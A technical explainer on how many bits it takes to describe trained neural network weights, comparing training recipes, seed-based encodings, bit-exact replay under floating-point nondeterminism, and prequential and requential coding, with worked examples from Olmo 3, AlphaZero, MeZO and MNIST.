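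The side information can be the raw archive instead of the finished dataset. Most of Olmo's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from the archive, and the final mix contains about 3.15 billion. A receiver who has the archive would need a list of which documents to keep, which would take about 3 gigabytes, and a repeat count for each document, which would add about another gigabyte. The receiver would also have to run the code that strips boilerplate from the pages and get the mix's papers and program code from elsewhere. But for the web text, which is 76% of the mix, 4 gigabytes replaces well over a terabyte.

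In principle, the sender could also leave out the list and let the receiver rerun the filters. The filters include classifiers, small trained models that sort pages by topic and quality. Some of the topic labels used to train them came from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two commercial OpenAI models. The code cannot reproduce those labels without the OpenAI models, so the recipe would have to include either the labels or the finished classifiers.

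An earlier version of the same model could also serve as side information. Developers usually train a base model on general text, then train it further to follow instructions and reason step by step. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives 45 billion tokens for this later training in the Olmo 3 family. At 2.9 bits per token, those tokens take about 16 gigabytes. A receiver who has the 32B base model could rebuild the finished model from a message that includes the new data and is about a quarter as long as the finished model's weights. For the 7B model, the new data take slightly more space than the weights.

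### When the program makes its own data

For AlphaZero, the game-playing system that Finzi and colleagues use as an example, the sender has no human games to transmit. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible moves. It trains the network on the positions and results, then plays more games with the improved network. A receiver with the same program and seed can regenerate each game when training needs it.

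DeepMind's published design for the chess network has a first layer of 256 filters, followed by 19 blocks of two layers each. The 38 layers in these blocks have 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights each, or about 590,000. With the first layer and the output layers, the total is about 23 million weights, or 47 megabytes at 16 bits each.

The length of the code is less certain, because DeepMind released only an outline of the training program. The rules of chess take a few hundred lines, and the search, the network and the training loop should need at most a few thousand. If the whole program were as long as nanochat, it would still be only 1/140 the length of the weights.

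A record of the games would be much longer than either. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself during training. At 100 moves per game, counting both players, and five bits per move (enough to pick one of 32 legal moves), the record would take about 2.75 gigabytes, nearly 60 times the size of the weights. The compressed text for Olmo 3 32B is about 32 times the size of its weights. But because AlphaZero's program generates the games, K(data) is at most the length of the program and seed plus a constant. This length doesn't grow with the computation needed to turn the rules into skilled play, which can be enormous.

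As with microgpt, the comparison is fair only if both descriptions treat the software libraries as given, because the libraries are far larger than AlphaZero's weights. The program could instead compute derivatives with its own code, as microgpt does, but that version of AlphaZero would be impractically slow.

Developers also use the term "synthetic data" for text written by another language model, but sending the generator instead of the data saves space only when the generator is short or the receiver already has it. For Olmo 3's second stage, the team had a model write new mathematics problems and solutions based on an existing collection. The result was about 1.14 billion tokens, which would compress to roughly 0.4 gigabytes. If the model that wrote them had 32 billion parameters, its weights would take 64 gigabytes, so sending the text would take much less space than sending the model.

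### Public data are not free

A fair comparison of the recipe and the weights has to give the receiver the same side information in both cases. The training data and the weights of a model like Olmo 3 are both public, and the address for one is as short as the address for the other. If the data don't count toward the recipe's length because anyone can download them, the weights shouldn't count either. Describing the weights then takes only a few dozen bytes, which is less than the training code takes.

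A web address also works only as long as someone else stores the terabytes behind it. Ettinger and colleagues note that the training mixes they released are reconstructions of what the models sampled during training. The reconstructions contain all the tokens but may not keep them in the original order, which a recipe for the exact weights requires.

Sometimes the data are available and the weights are not. For example, two laboratories may hold copies of the same archive when one of them trains a new model on it. That laboratory can send the other a recipe of less than a megabyte, and the other can rebuild the model if it has the computers and can repeat the run exactly. In this case, the recipe is a short description of the weights, given the archive.

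When the data archive isn't counted, a short training program shows only how little its programmers had to write. The trained network may still contain a lot of information. Nothing in nanochat's 8,304 lines of code would let a model name the capital of Mongolia, so if the trained model can name it, it learned the answer from the training text. For AlphaZero, a short program does show that the trained network contains little information, because the rules, the learning algorithm and the seed are enough to determine everything the network learned about chess.

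## Rebuilding the weights by running the recipe again

The recipe for Olmo 3 describes its exact weights only if a second run would produce the same weights, and it probably would not. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that following even a fully published recipe like Olmo's would produce slightly different weights because of how computers add numbers.

### Why the same code and seed give different weights

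Training programs use floating-point numbers, which hold a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after nearly every operation. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give a three-number example in 32-bit arithmetic:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding a millionth to one changes nothing. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the millionth is added, so the result keeps it.

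A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. In some of the fastest code, each group of threads adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change from run to run. Qiang and colleagues trace much of the problem to one such sum in the gradient calculation for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others.

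Other differences appear when the hardware changes. Splitting the work among four GPUs instead of two changes how the sums are grouped. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, and some replace numbers very close to zero with zero. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces a different random sequence on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Ordinary data-loading code may also change the order of the examples when the number of machines changes.

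### From one bit to a different network

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how a tiny difference in starting weights affects training. They trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with every source of randomness held fixed. Before the second run, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

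After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks themselves still differed substantially. Over many such runs, changing one bit produced about as much variation as changing all the starting weights.

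In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy and then trained both with the same data and the same random choices. Disturbing a single weight at the start of training sent the copies to different solutions, but the same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5% of training. The gap between the copies did not grow exponentially, contrary to what a simple model of chaos would predict. Reordering the hidden units did not remove the gap, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than two arrangements of the same one.

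Summers and Dinneen found no such early window. When they kept everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness only afterward, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start. However, Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once, while Summers and Dinneen continued the randomness until the end of training. Rounding differences on real hardware also continue throughout training, since they recur at every step.

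### What bit-exact replay requires

An exact rerun needs the same examples in the same order, the same random numbers and the same rounding. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) uses a log built for this purpose, with a 32-byte record for each microbatch, the small group of examples that the GPU processes at once. The record includes the random seed, the step size and the update number, and a separate file lists the examples. With the software and the type of GPU held fixed, a rerun of further training on a language model reproduced all 2,775,208,960 of the model's stored values, as well as the running averages that the optimizer keeps. A replay that starts partway through a run needs those averages, because identical weights with different averages would train differently from then on.

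A million such records take 32 megabytes, compared with 5.6 gigabytes for the weights at 16 bits each. Much of the log is also redundant. For example, the program computes every microbatch seed from one base seed, so a shorter message could include the base seed and the rule instead of every seed.

Specifying a fixed environment takes few bits, but it restricts where the recipe can be rerun. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a standard training library, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. Determinism can also slow training. Qiang and colleagues found that forcing a fixed order of addition slowed a widely used attention gradient calculation by up to 37.9%, and they recovered part of the loss by rescheduling the work so that fewer processors sat idle. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report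 on a leading Chinese model by its developers, describes deterministic training code with "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure. One fix gives each processor its own place to accumulate results, then adds these partial totals in a set order.

Exact replay on different hardware takes more work. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that performs every operation in the same order, with the same rounding, on CPUs and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Its random-number generator computes each value directly from the seed and the value's position, so the values don't depend on how the machine divides the work. They used the library to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens with the single seed 42.

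The training code ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. Active training took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs. Ordinary code would have taken about four days, based on the speed the team measured on the same machines. Engineering problems forced several restarts, and the team used the repeated steps to check that the new weights matched the old ones. Anyone can now replay a single step on a home computer and compare the result with the published record. Replaying the whole run on one of the original GPUs would take about two and a half years.

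*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a fixed order of addition by making the sums exact. It uses MXFP4, which stores each number in about four bits. Products of such coarse numbers are whole multiples of a common unit, and a 32-bit total can hold any whole number below 2²⁴ without rounding. If every partial sum stays below that limit, any order of addition gives the same result. In the paper's test, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs, and the program calculates the rest with slower, exact arithmetic.

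An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way for 200 steps was bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time of each step for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% for smaller ones. This overhead is far lower than that of OPEN-1B's approach, but the test covered only 200 steps, compared with OPEN-1B's 80,957.

### Randomness that nobody recorded

If the order of addition depended on timing, the finished weights depend on choices that the recipe does not record. Summers and Dinneen note that cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, produces variation of this kind. A user can switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but cannot control it with a seed. A complete recipe must therefore include a log of every outcome that the rest of the recipe leaves open, and the length of that log adds a term to the earlier bound on K(weights). Zhou,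 Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that hardware glitches can silently corrupt a long training run. The log must record these glitches too, because a rerun on sound hardware would otherwise produce the wrong weights.

The necessary length of the log depends on how the receiver's machine calculates differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat a company's training run on another type of GPU. Both parties calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. This usually removes the difference between the GPUs, but not when their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2 but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The company therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result is close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the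 same way. With this log, runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights.

For GPT-2, the compressed log takes about 20 megabytes per step. The test run was one pass through 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare, or about 2,150 steps, so the whole log would fill roughly 43 gigabytes. The model's weights take less than half a gigabyte, so the log is useless as a shorter description of them.

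Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, because on average the auditor had to correct only about 21 of the 92 million logged values per step. Identifying those 21 positions takes about 70 bytes per step, or 150 kilobytes for the run. The company cannot send this shorter log because it doesn't know in advance which GPU the auditor will use. A sender who had both GPUs could run the training on each and list only the corrections.

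Srivastava and colleagues also consider a dishonest company exploiting rounding decisions that could go either way. With n such decisions, the company could choose among 2ⁿ models, all of which would pass the audit. Specifying one of them takes n bits, as if the recipe had an additional n-bit seed.

### Networks stored as lists of seeds

Some training methods have a history so simple that it can serve as the file format. Such and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm of this kind in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017). It trains networks to play Atari video games without gradients. Each generation has about 1,000 networks. The program keeps the 20 that score best, copies them, and adds a little random noise to every weight of each copy:

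θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ)

Here θₙ is the list of weights after n generations, and σ sets the size of the mutations (0.002 for Atari). The generator ε turns the seed τₙ into one random number per weight. The starting weights θ₀ also come from a seed, so the list τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ determines the network.

The Atari network has about 4 million weights, which take up 16 megabytes at 32 bits each. After 500 generations, a list of four-byte seeds takes up 2 kilobytes, 8,000 times less. The seeds could be even shorter, because each one only has to distinguish a network from the other offspring of the same parent, and ten bits are enough to do that for 1,000 offspring.

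This recipe needs no data, unlike one for Olmo 3. Finding good seeds took a huge number of games, but the receiver doesn't have to play any of them because the list includes only the ancestors that survived. Everything the network learned from the games is in the choice of seeds, at about ten bits per generation. Replay is also less fragile than ordinary training because it only adds noise to each weight separately, generation by generation, so there are no long sums for the hardware to reorder. The sender and receiver still need the same random-number generator.

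Rebuilding a network takes longer than loading a file, as *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) notes, and the work grows with the number of generations. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) avoids this when many computers share the search. Each computer keeps a copy of the current parents, so a message describing a child needs only the parent's identifier and one new seed, no matter how many generations came before.

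MeZO, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), applies a similar idea to a language model that has already been trained. At each step it draws a seed and generates from it a random direction z, with one number per weight. It measures the loss on a batch of examples twice, once after moving the weights a small distance ε along z and once after moving them the same distance the other way. The difference gives the slope in that direction:

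g = (loss at θ + εz − loss at θ − εz) / 2ε

θ ← θ − η g z

where η is the step size. If ε is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.301 and 2.299, then g is 1, and each weight moves by η times its entry in z, in the direction that lowers the loss.

The batch affects the weights only through the single number g, however many examples it contains. A receiver who has the original model can therefore rebuild the fine-tuned one from the seeds and the values of g, without the examples. One master seed can generate all the others. The values of g for 20,000 steps take up 80 kilobytes at four bytes each, compared with 26 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

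Before each update, MeZO moves the weights along z, back past the starting point, and then to the starting point again. Because of rounding, these moves don't cancel exactly, so the receiver must repeat them to get a bit-exact result, but it can skip the loss calculations.

MeZO's file grows with the number of steps. FedKSeed, a later method for fine-tuning one model across many devices, draws its seeds from a fixed pool. Steps that reuse a seed move the weights along the same direction, so their effects can be added together and stored as one total per seed, however long training lasts.

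### Training in a random subspace

A fixed pool of directions confines the weights to a small slice of all possible settings. Li and colleagues had studied such slices earlier, in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They wrote the D weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + P v

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a random table with D rows and d columns, and v is a list of d numbers. Training uses ordinary gradients but adjusts only v. Since a seed can generate both θ₀ and P, the file needs only the seed and the d numbers.

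Li and colleagues then increased d until the network performed well. In a toy problem with 1,000 weights and ten independent conditions to satisfy, training succeeded once d reached ten. For a network with 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits, about 750 numbers were enough. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 kilobytes for the weights.

However, Li and colleagues used a lenient criterion, counting a network as successful once it reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. For a digit classifier that normally gets about 98% right, the threshold is around 88%. Matching the full accuracy takes a larger d.

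Some tasks need very few dimensions. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks trained to solve a physics equation reached the same loss with ten adjustable numbers as with all their weights, though training took longer. However, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) reports that the measured d depends on the optimizer and on how close to the full network's loss counts as a match. In its experiments, deleting most of a network's weights and retraining the rest often gave a low loss with fewer numbers than a random subspace needed. But a file for such a network must also state which weights remain. Naming one position among 199,210 weights takes up to 18 bits, which could cancel much of the advantage.

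| Method | What the file holds | Example | File | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (Such and colleagues) | One seed per generation | 500 generations, 4 million weights | 2 KB | 16 MB |
| MeZO | A seed and one number per step; the receiver has the original model | 20,000 steps, 13 billion weights | 80 KB | 26 GB |
| Random subspace (Li and colleagues) | A seed and d numbers | d = 750, 199,210 weights | 3 KB | 0.8 MB |

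None of these formats can shorten the file of a network trained in the ordinary way. They work because the training method can only reach weights that have a short description. They are therefore no use for storing Olmo 3's own weights, but they may help a great deal when any network that performs the task will do.

### Runs that differ only in the seed

A receiver who runs the right recipe with the wrong seed usually gets a network with nearly the same overall score as the original. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points.

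Yet two of these classifiers gave different answers on 10.7% of the test images, on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 18%, so they shared many of their errors but far from all. The disagreement rate was 10.6% when only the order of the data changed, and 10.5% when only cuDNN's timing noise was left uncontrolled. Two runs of a small language model with different starting weights disagreed about the most likely next word 17.3% of the time. But the sources of randomness do not always matter equally. Srivastava and colleagues found that switching between types of GPU changed the weights and outputs much less than reordering the data did.

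*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds throughout training. At first, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. The models' predictions then quickly became more alike, diverged sharply, and slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words.

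Occasionally a seed leads to an unstable training run. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differ in starting weights and data order. Two of them had sudden jumps in the loss during training, and their predictions ended up much further from the others'. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds per image-classification test and found that the seed of the original run can also affect how well methods for removing the influence of particular training examples work later.

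A receiver who only needs similar accuracy can therefore pick any seed and check that training went normally. Leaving out the seed shortens the message by only eight bytes, but accepting a slightly different network also removes the need for a rounding log or for code that runs several times slower. If the receiver needs the same answer in every case, they have to replay the original run exactly or get the weights.

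## Encoding the training run instead of the weights

In prequential coding, the sender and receiver train identical copies of a network. At every stage, the sender compresses the next batch of training text with its partly trained copy, and the receiver unpacks it with its own, so they don't need a separate language model.

### Sending each batch through the current model

Before the first message, the two parties agree on the architecture, the starting weights, the seed and the update rule. Write P₀ for the untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch, X₀, with the probabilities that P₀ assigns to it, which takes log₂ 1/P₀(X₀) bits. The receiver decodes the batch with an identical copy of P₀. Both then train their copies on X₀ and get the same improved model, P₁, which encodes the next batch. After T batches the receiver has all the training data and also the trained model, although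 the sender never transmitted a single weight. The total length is

L_preq = log₂ 1/P₀(X₀) + log₂ 1/P₁(X₁) + … + log₂ 1/P_{T−1}(X_{T−1}).

Each term is the loss, in bits, on a batch just before the model trains on it. For a single pass through the data, the code length is therefore the area under the loss curve, which training programs already record.

A model that only counts letters is enough to try this out. It predicts that the next letter is A with probability

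(number of As so far + 1) / (number of letters so far + 2),

and otherwise B. Suppose the data are AAAAAAAB. The first A has probability 1/2 and costs 1 bit. The second has probability 2/3 and costs 0.58 bits, and by the seventh the cost is down to 0.19. The B then comes as a surprise, with probability 1/9, and costs 3.17 bits. The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 for a code that spends one bit on every letter. The receiver ends up with the eight letters and with the trained model, which now gives A a probability of 0.8.

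The sender's and receiver's copies of the model have to agree exactly, so prequential coding needs everything that bit-exact replay needs. If they differ, the receiver may decode a wrong token and train on it, and its copy may drift further from the sender's with every batch.

### Sixty thousand labels in half a kilobyte

The idea dates from the 1980s, but *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed how well it works for deep networks. In the paper's setting, the receiver already has the images and needs only their labels. For 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, a code without any model takes log₂ 10 bits per label, or 199 kilobits in total. A network that recognises digits can shorten this, but the message must then include enough information for the receiver to reconstruct the network.

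The established way to encode the weights was a variational code, which describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact number. A wide curve takes fewer bits to send but leaves the weight vague, so the labels take more bits. Training minimises the total. Blier and Ollivier compared this with prequential coding and with several ways of sending the weights directly. The lengths are in kilobits.

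| Code | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits | more than 8,600 | more than 428,000 |
| Random subspace | more than 9.28 | more than 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The entries with "more than" count the model but not the labels. The random-subspace networks were also much less accurate than the prequential networks, at 90% versus 99.5% on the digits and 70% versus 93.3% on the photographs.

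The variational method trains the network to minimise the code length, yet its code was five times as long on the digits, and twice as long on the photographs, as the code from ordinary training with a different way of counting the bits. Blier and Ollivier could not explain this odd result. The bell curves may be too crude an approximation, or the optimiser may not find the best ones.

A receiver who already has the images can recover all 60,000 labels and a trained network from the 4.10 kilobits, or about 510 bytes. The images take up about 47 megabytes, at 784 bytes each, so the 510 bytes alone don't describe the network. The figure is still remarkably small as a measure of how much information the labels add to the images.

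Large networks encode the first labels inefficiently under this code because they overfit the few examples they have seen and predict the next ones poorly. After 1,000 photographs, one of the CIFAR networks needed fewer bits per label than the model-free code, but its total code length took 5,000 photographs to catch up. Blier and Ollivier reduced the problem by switching between models during encoding. They also retrained the network at a series of checkpoints and used each version for a whole block of labels. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) instead trains one network continuously and lets it revisit old examples, which the receiver can do too. Its codes for the same kind of image datasets were much shorter than the earlier ones.

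### How many of the bits describe the model

A prequential message describes the data and the model together. To find the model's share, researchers usually subtract what the data would cost a receiver who already had the final model:

model's share ≈ sum over all batches of [log₂ 1/P_t(X_t) − log₂ 1/P_T(X_t)].

This difference is roughly the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large only when the loss improves steadily over a long period. Blier and Ollivier already interpreted the difference as the information that the trained weights hold about the data.

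The reasoning behind it is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the symmetry of information. Up to small terms,

K(model) = K(data and model) − K(data | model).

Nobody can compute either term on the right, so the estimate replaces both with the lengths of particular codes. The result can be too low, as the eight letters show. Under the final model, the seven As take 0.32 bits each and the B takes 2.32, for a total of 4.58 bits, so the estimate for the model's share is 6.17 − 4.58 = 1.59 bits. But the model's final state is the number of As, from zero to eight, and the counting rule makes all nine numbers equally likely in advance. Naming one of them takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, about twice the estimate.

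The error is in the subtracted term. A receiver who has the final model and knows there were eight letters can work out that seven were As. The receiver then needs only the position of the B, which takes 3 bits, not 4.58. Subtracting 3 from 6.17 gives the right answer, 3.17 bits.

Finzi and colleagues state this objection more generally. Each code length is only an upper bound on the corresponding complexity, and subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound. They add that the theorem ignores computing time. Even if the estimate were right, it would only show that some program of that length produces the model, and that program might run far longer than training did. No one knows how to write that program down either, so the estimate is not the length of a message that anyone could send.

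Researchers use it all the same, because it needs nothing except a loss curve. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models, each at the point in training where it had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. The estimates follow

model's share ≈ 600,000 × √N bits,

where N is the number of parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that comes to about 19 bits per parameter, which is worse than listing the weights at 16 bits. But a list of weights grows in proportion to N and the estimate grows only with its square root, so the two should cross. For weights rounded to four bits, the predicted crossing is at 20 to 30 billion parameters. That is an extrapolation beyond the models tested, from an exponent that is uncertain by 0.1 either way, so the crossing point could easily be somewhere else.

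The shape of loss curves would suggest growth slower than N. Late in training the loss is almost flat, so another billion tokens add a lot to the length of the full prequential code but very little to the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

What should count as the model's share also depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on information transfer, object that the usual estimate includes noise. A network can memorise random labels until its training loss is zero, and the estimate then includes every bit of those labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new data instead of its training loss. Random labels then give a value near zero, and training that makes a model worse on new data can give a negative value. Donoway and colleagues want to know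 whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something or only brings out what it could already do, so memorised noise is a nuisance for them. But a description of the weights must include that noise, because weights that have memorised a million random labels contain those labels.

### What prequential regret bounds

In October 2026 Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, put part of the heuristic on a firmer footing. They study classifiers, and call the difference between the prequential code length and the final model's loss on its training labels the prequential regret:

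R = L_preq − L_final.

Their theorem concerns a particular code for the weights. Keep the training images fixed, draw a new set of labels from whatever process produced the real ones, train a network, and repeat this many times. The final weights θ will vary, and each possible θ turns up with some probability T(θ). A code designed for these probabilities describes θ in log₂ 1/T(θ) bits, so weights that turn up in one run out of 1,024 take 10 bits. Yang and colleagues proved that, on average, the regret is at least as long as this description. For a training procedure with no randomness of its own, the result is

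average R ≥ average of log₂ 1/T(θ) + a penalty,

where the penalty is never negative and measures how much worse the partly trained models predict the labels than the true probabilities would. If training does make random choices, the bits that describe only those choices drop out of the bound.

The proof treats the images as side information and the weights as discrete, which they are on any computer, and it assumes that the regret is not negative. Its main assumption is that the trained network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone who knew only the final weights would. This tends to be true when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different labelings would have led to the same weights. It fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be recovered from its weights.

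The letter-counting model violates this assumption. It gives the string AAAAAAAB a probability of 0.8⁷ × 0.2, or about 0.042. If the letters are independent draws, someone who knew only the final count would give the string a probability of 1/8, since the B could be in any of eight places. That is why the regret of 1.59 bits is below the 3.17 bits that the model needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no practical way to check this assumption for a real network.

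Even where the theorem applies, it is less informative about the length of a weight file than its wording suggests, because the probabilities T already include the true relation between images and labels. If a photograph of a cat almost always gets the label "cat", redrawing the labels changes almost nothing, nearly every run ends in the same weights, and describing them takes few bits however much the network had to learn. The sender and the receiver would both have to know T to use the code, and anyone who knew T would have little need for the network.

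Yang and colleagues could not test the theorem directly, so they tested whether regret predicts generalization. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, the batch size, the seed and a setting that keeps weights small. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. The only other measure in the comparison based purely on the weights had a correlation of 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. Regret predicted the gap about as well in 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Three of those networks had negative regret, contrary to the assumption, and all three had barely learned their training images, with accuracies below 25%.

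The correlation of 0.92 between regret and the generalization gap is less surprising given how the two are calculated. Regret is the loss of earlier versions of the network on images they had not yet seen, minus the final network's loss on its training images. The generalization gap is the final network's loss on new images, minus the same training loss. The two would therefore move together even if regret had nothing to do with the number of bits in the weights. The experiment supports regret as a predictor of overfitting that takes little compute, but it is weak evidence for the theorem.

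### Sending only the teacher's choices

A prequential code still has to encode the exact training text, even if the model learns little from it. A model trained on a different sample of the same kind of text would work just as well, so a sender who only cares how well the model works doesn't need the bits that specify the particular sample.

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids most of this overhead by using two models, a student that the receiver will rebuild and a teacher that trains on real data and stays with the sender. At each step, the sender and receiver use the current student and a shared seed to generate the same numbered list of candidate batches. The sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate and transmits its number. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both train their copies of the student on it. The student therefore trains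 only on batches it generated itself, and the sender never transmits any real text.

The rule for picking a candidate makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution, so the student learns what it would have learned from text that the teacher wrote. If Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's, the number takes on average about

KL(Q‖P) = sum over x of Q(x) · log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)] bits.

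This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits long.

With a three-letter alphabet, one step can be done by hand. The simplest picking rule is to go down the list and accept each candidate with probability equal to its ratio Q/P divided by the largest such ratio, which here is 2.

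| Letter | Student, P | Teacher, Q | Ratio Q/P | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose the student's list begins A, C, B, and the seed also supplies the random numbers 0.62, 0.81 and 0.40. The sender rejects the A because 0.62 is above 1/4, rejects the C because 0.81 is above 1/2, accepts the B, and sends the message "3". The receiver generates the third candidate, B, and trains on it without knowing Q.

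On each try, the chance of drawing and accepting an A is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The chance is 1/4 for B and 1/8 for C. The accepted letters therefore occur in the ratio 1:2:1, the same as the teacher's.

The divergence is 1/4 × (−1) + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.25 bits. The actual message is longer because half of all candidates fail, and a simple code for the position of the first success takes 2 bits on average. Sending one of the teacher's letters directly, in a code based on the student's probabilities, would take only 1.75 bits, so the procedure isn't worth using for a single letter.

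This method saves bits when the sender handles many letters at once. For a batch of 1,000 letters with the same probabilities, the divergence is 250 bits and the overhead is at most about 21 bits. Sending the letters directly would take 1,750 bits.

### Codes of about one bit per parameter

Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of three kinds of data: web text split into single characters, small greyscale images split into pixels, and web text split into ordinary tokens. The weights of such a model take up 400 megabytes at 32 bits each, or 1.6 bits per token of training data. Rounded to four bits each, they take up 50 megabytes, or 0.2 bits per token. Qiu and colleagues assumed that the rounding does no harm, which favours this method.

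On all three datasets, the prequential code was longer than the 32-bit weights, which makes it useless as a description of the model alone. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token and was shorter than the 4-bit weights. The margin was wide for single characters and images, and narrower for ordinary text tokens. The heuristic estimate of the model's share, which relies on a dubious subtraction, was also much larger than the requential code. Finzi and colleagues had found the same in earlier experiments. Their heuristic estimates were typically several times larger, though they ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

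Part of the saving depends on keeping the teacher stable and close to the student. Any disagreement between them lengthens the message, even if it comes only from the teacher's fluctuations between batches, so Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also occasionally pause the student, reset the teacher to a copy of it, and retrain the teacher on real data until it performs as well as before. The new teacher tends to be closer to the student than the old one. This takes extra computation and data on the sender's side but doesn't lengthen the message.

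For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code for the training run takes about one bit per parameter, compared with about 60 for the compressed training text. The code's length per parameter falls as models grow, roughly as a power law if the smallest models are excluded.

Larger models also have shorter codes in absolute terms at fixed performance. Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of their smallest model as a target and examined how many bits each larger model needed to reach it. The number fell as the parameter count rose a hundredfold. Larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, so the sender has fewer examples to select.

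The same is true of ensembles. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight networks, with 77 million parameters each, and averaged the predictions within each group. All members of a group train on the same selected batches and differ only in their starting weights, so a single stream of messages is enough to rebuild the whole group. The group of eight reached the single network's final loss with a shorter message than the single network needed, although it has eight times as many weights.

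The experiment shows that parameter count is a poor guide to how many bits it takes to specify a network of a given quality. This does not mean that a large network is in itself simpler than a small one, because some of the saving comes from the extra computation the receiver does to unpack the large model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small model might also get a shorter code if a larger one helped to encode its training data.

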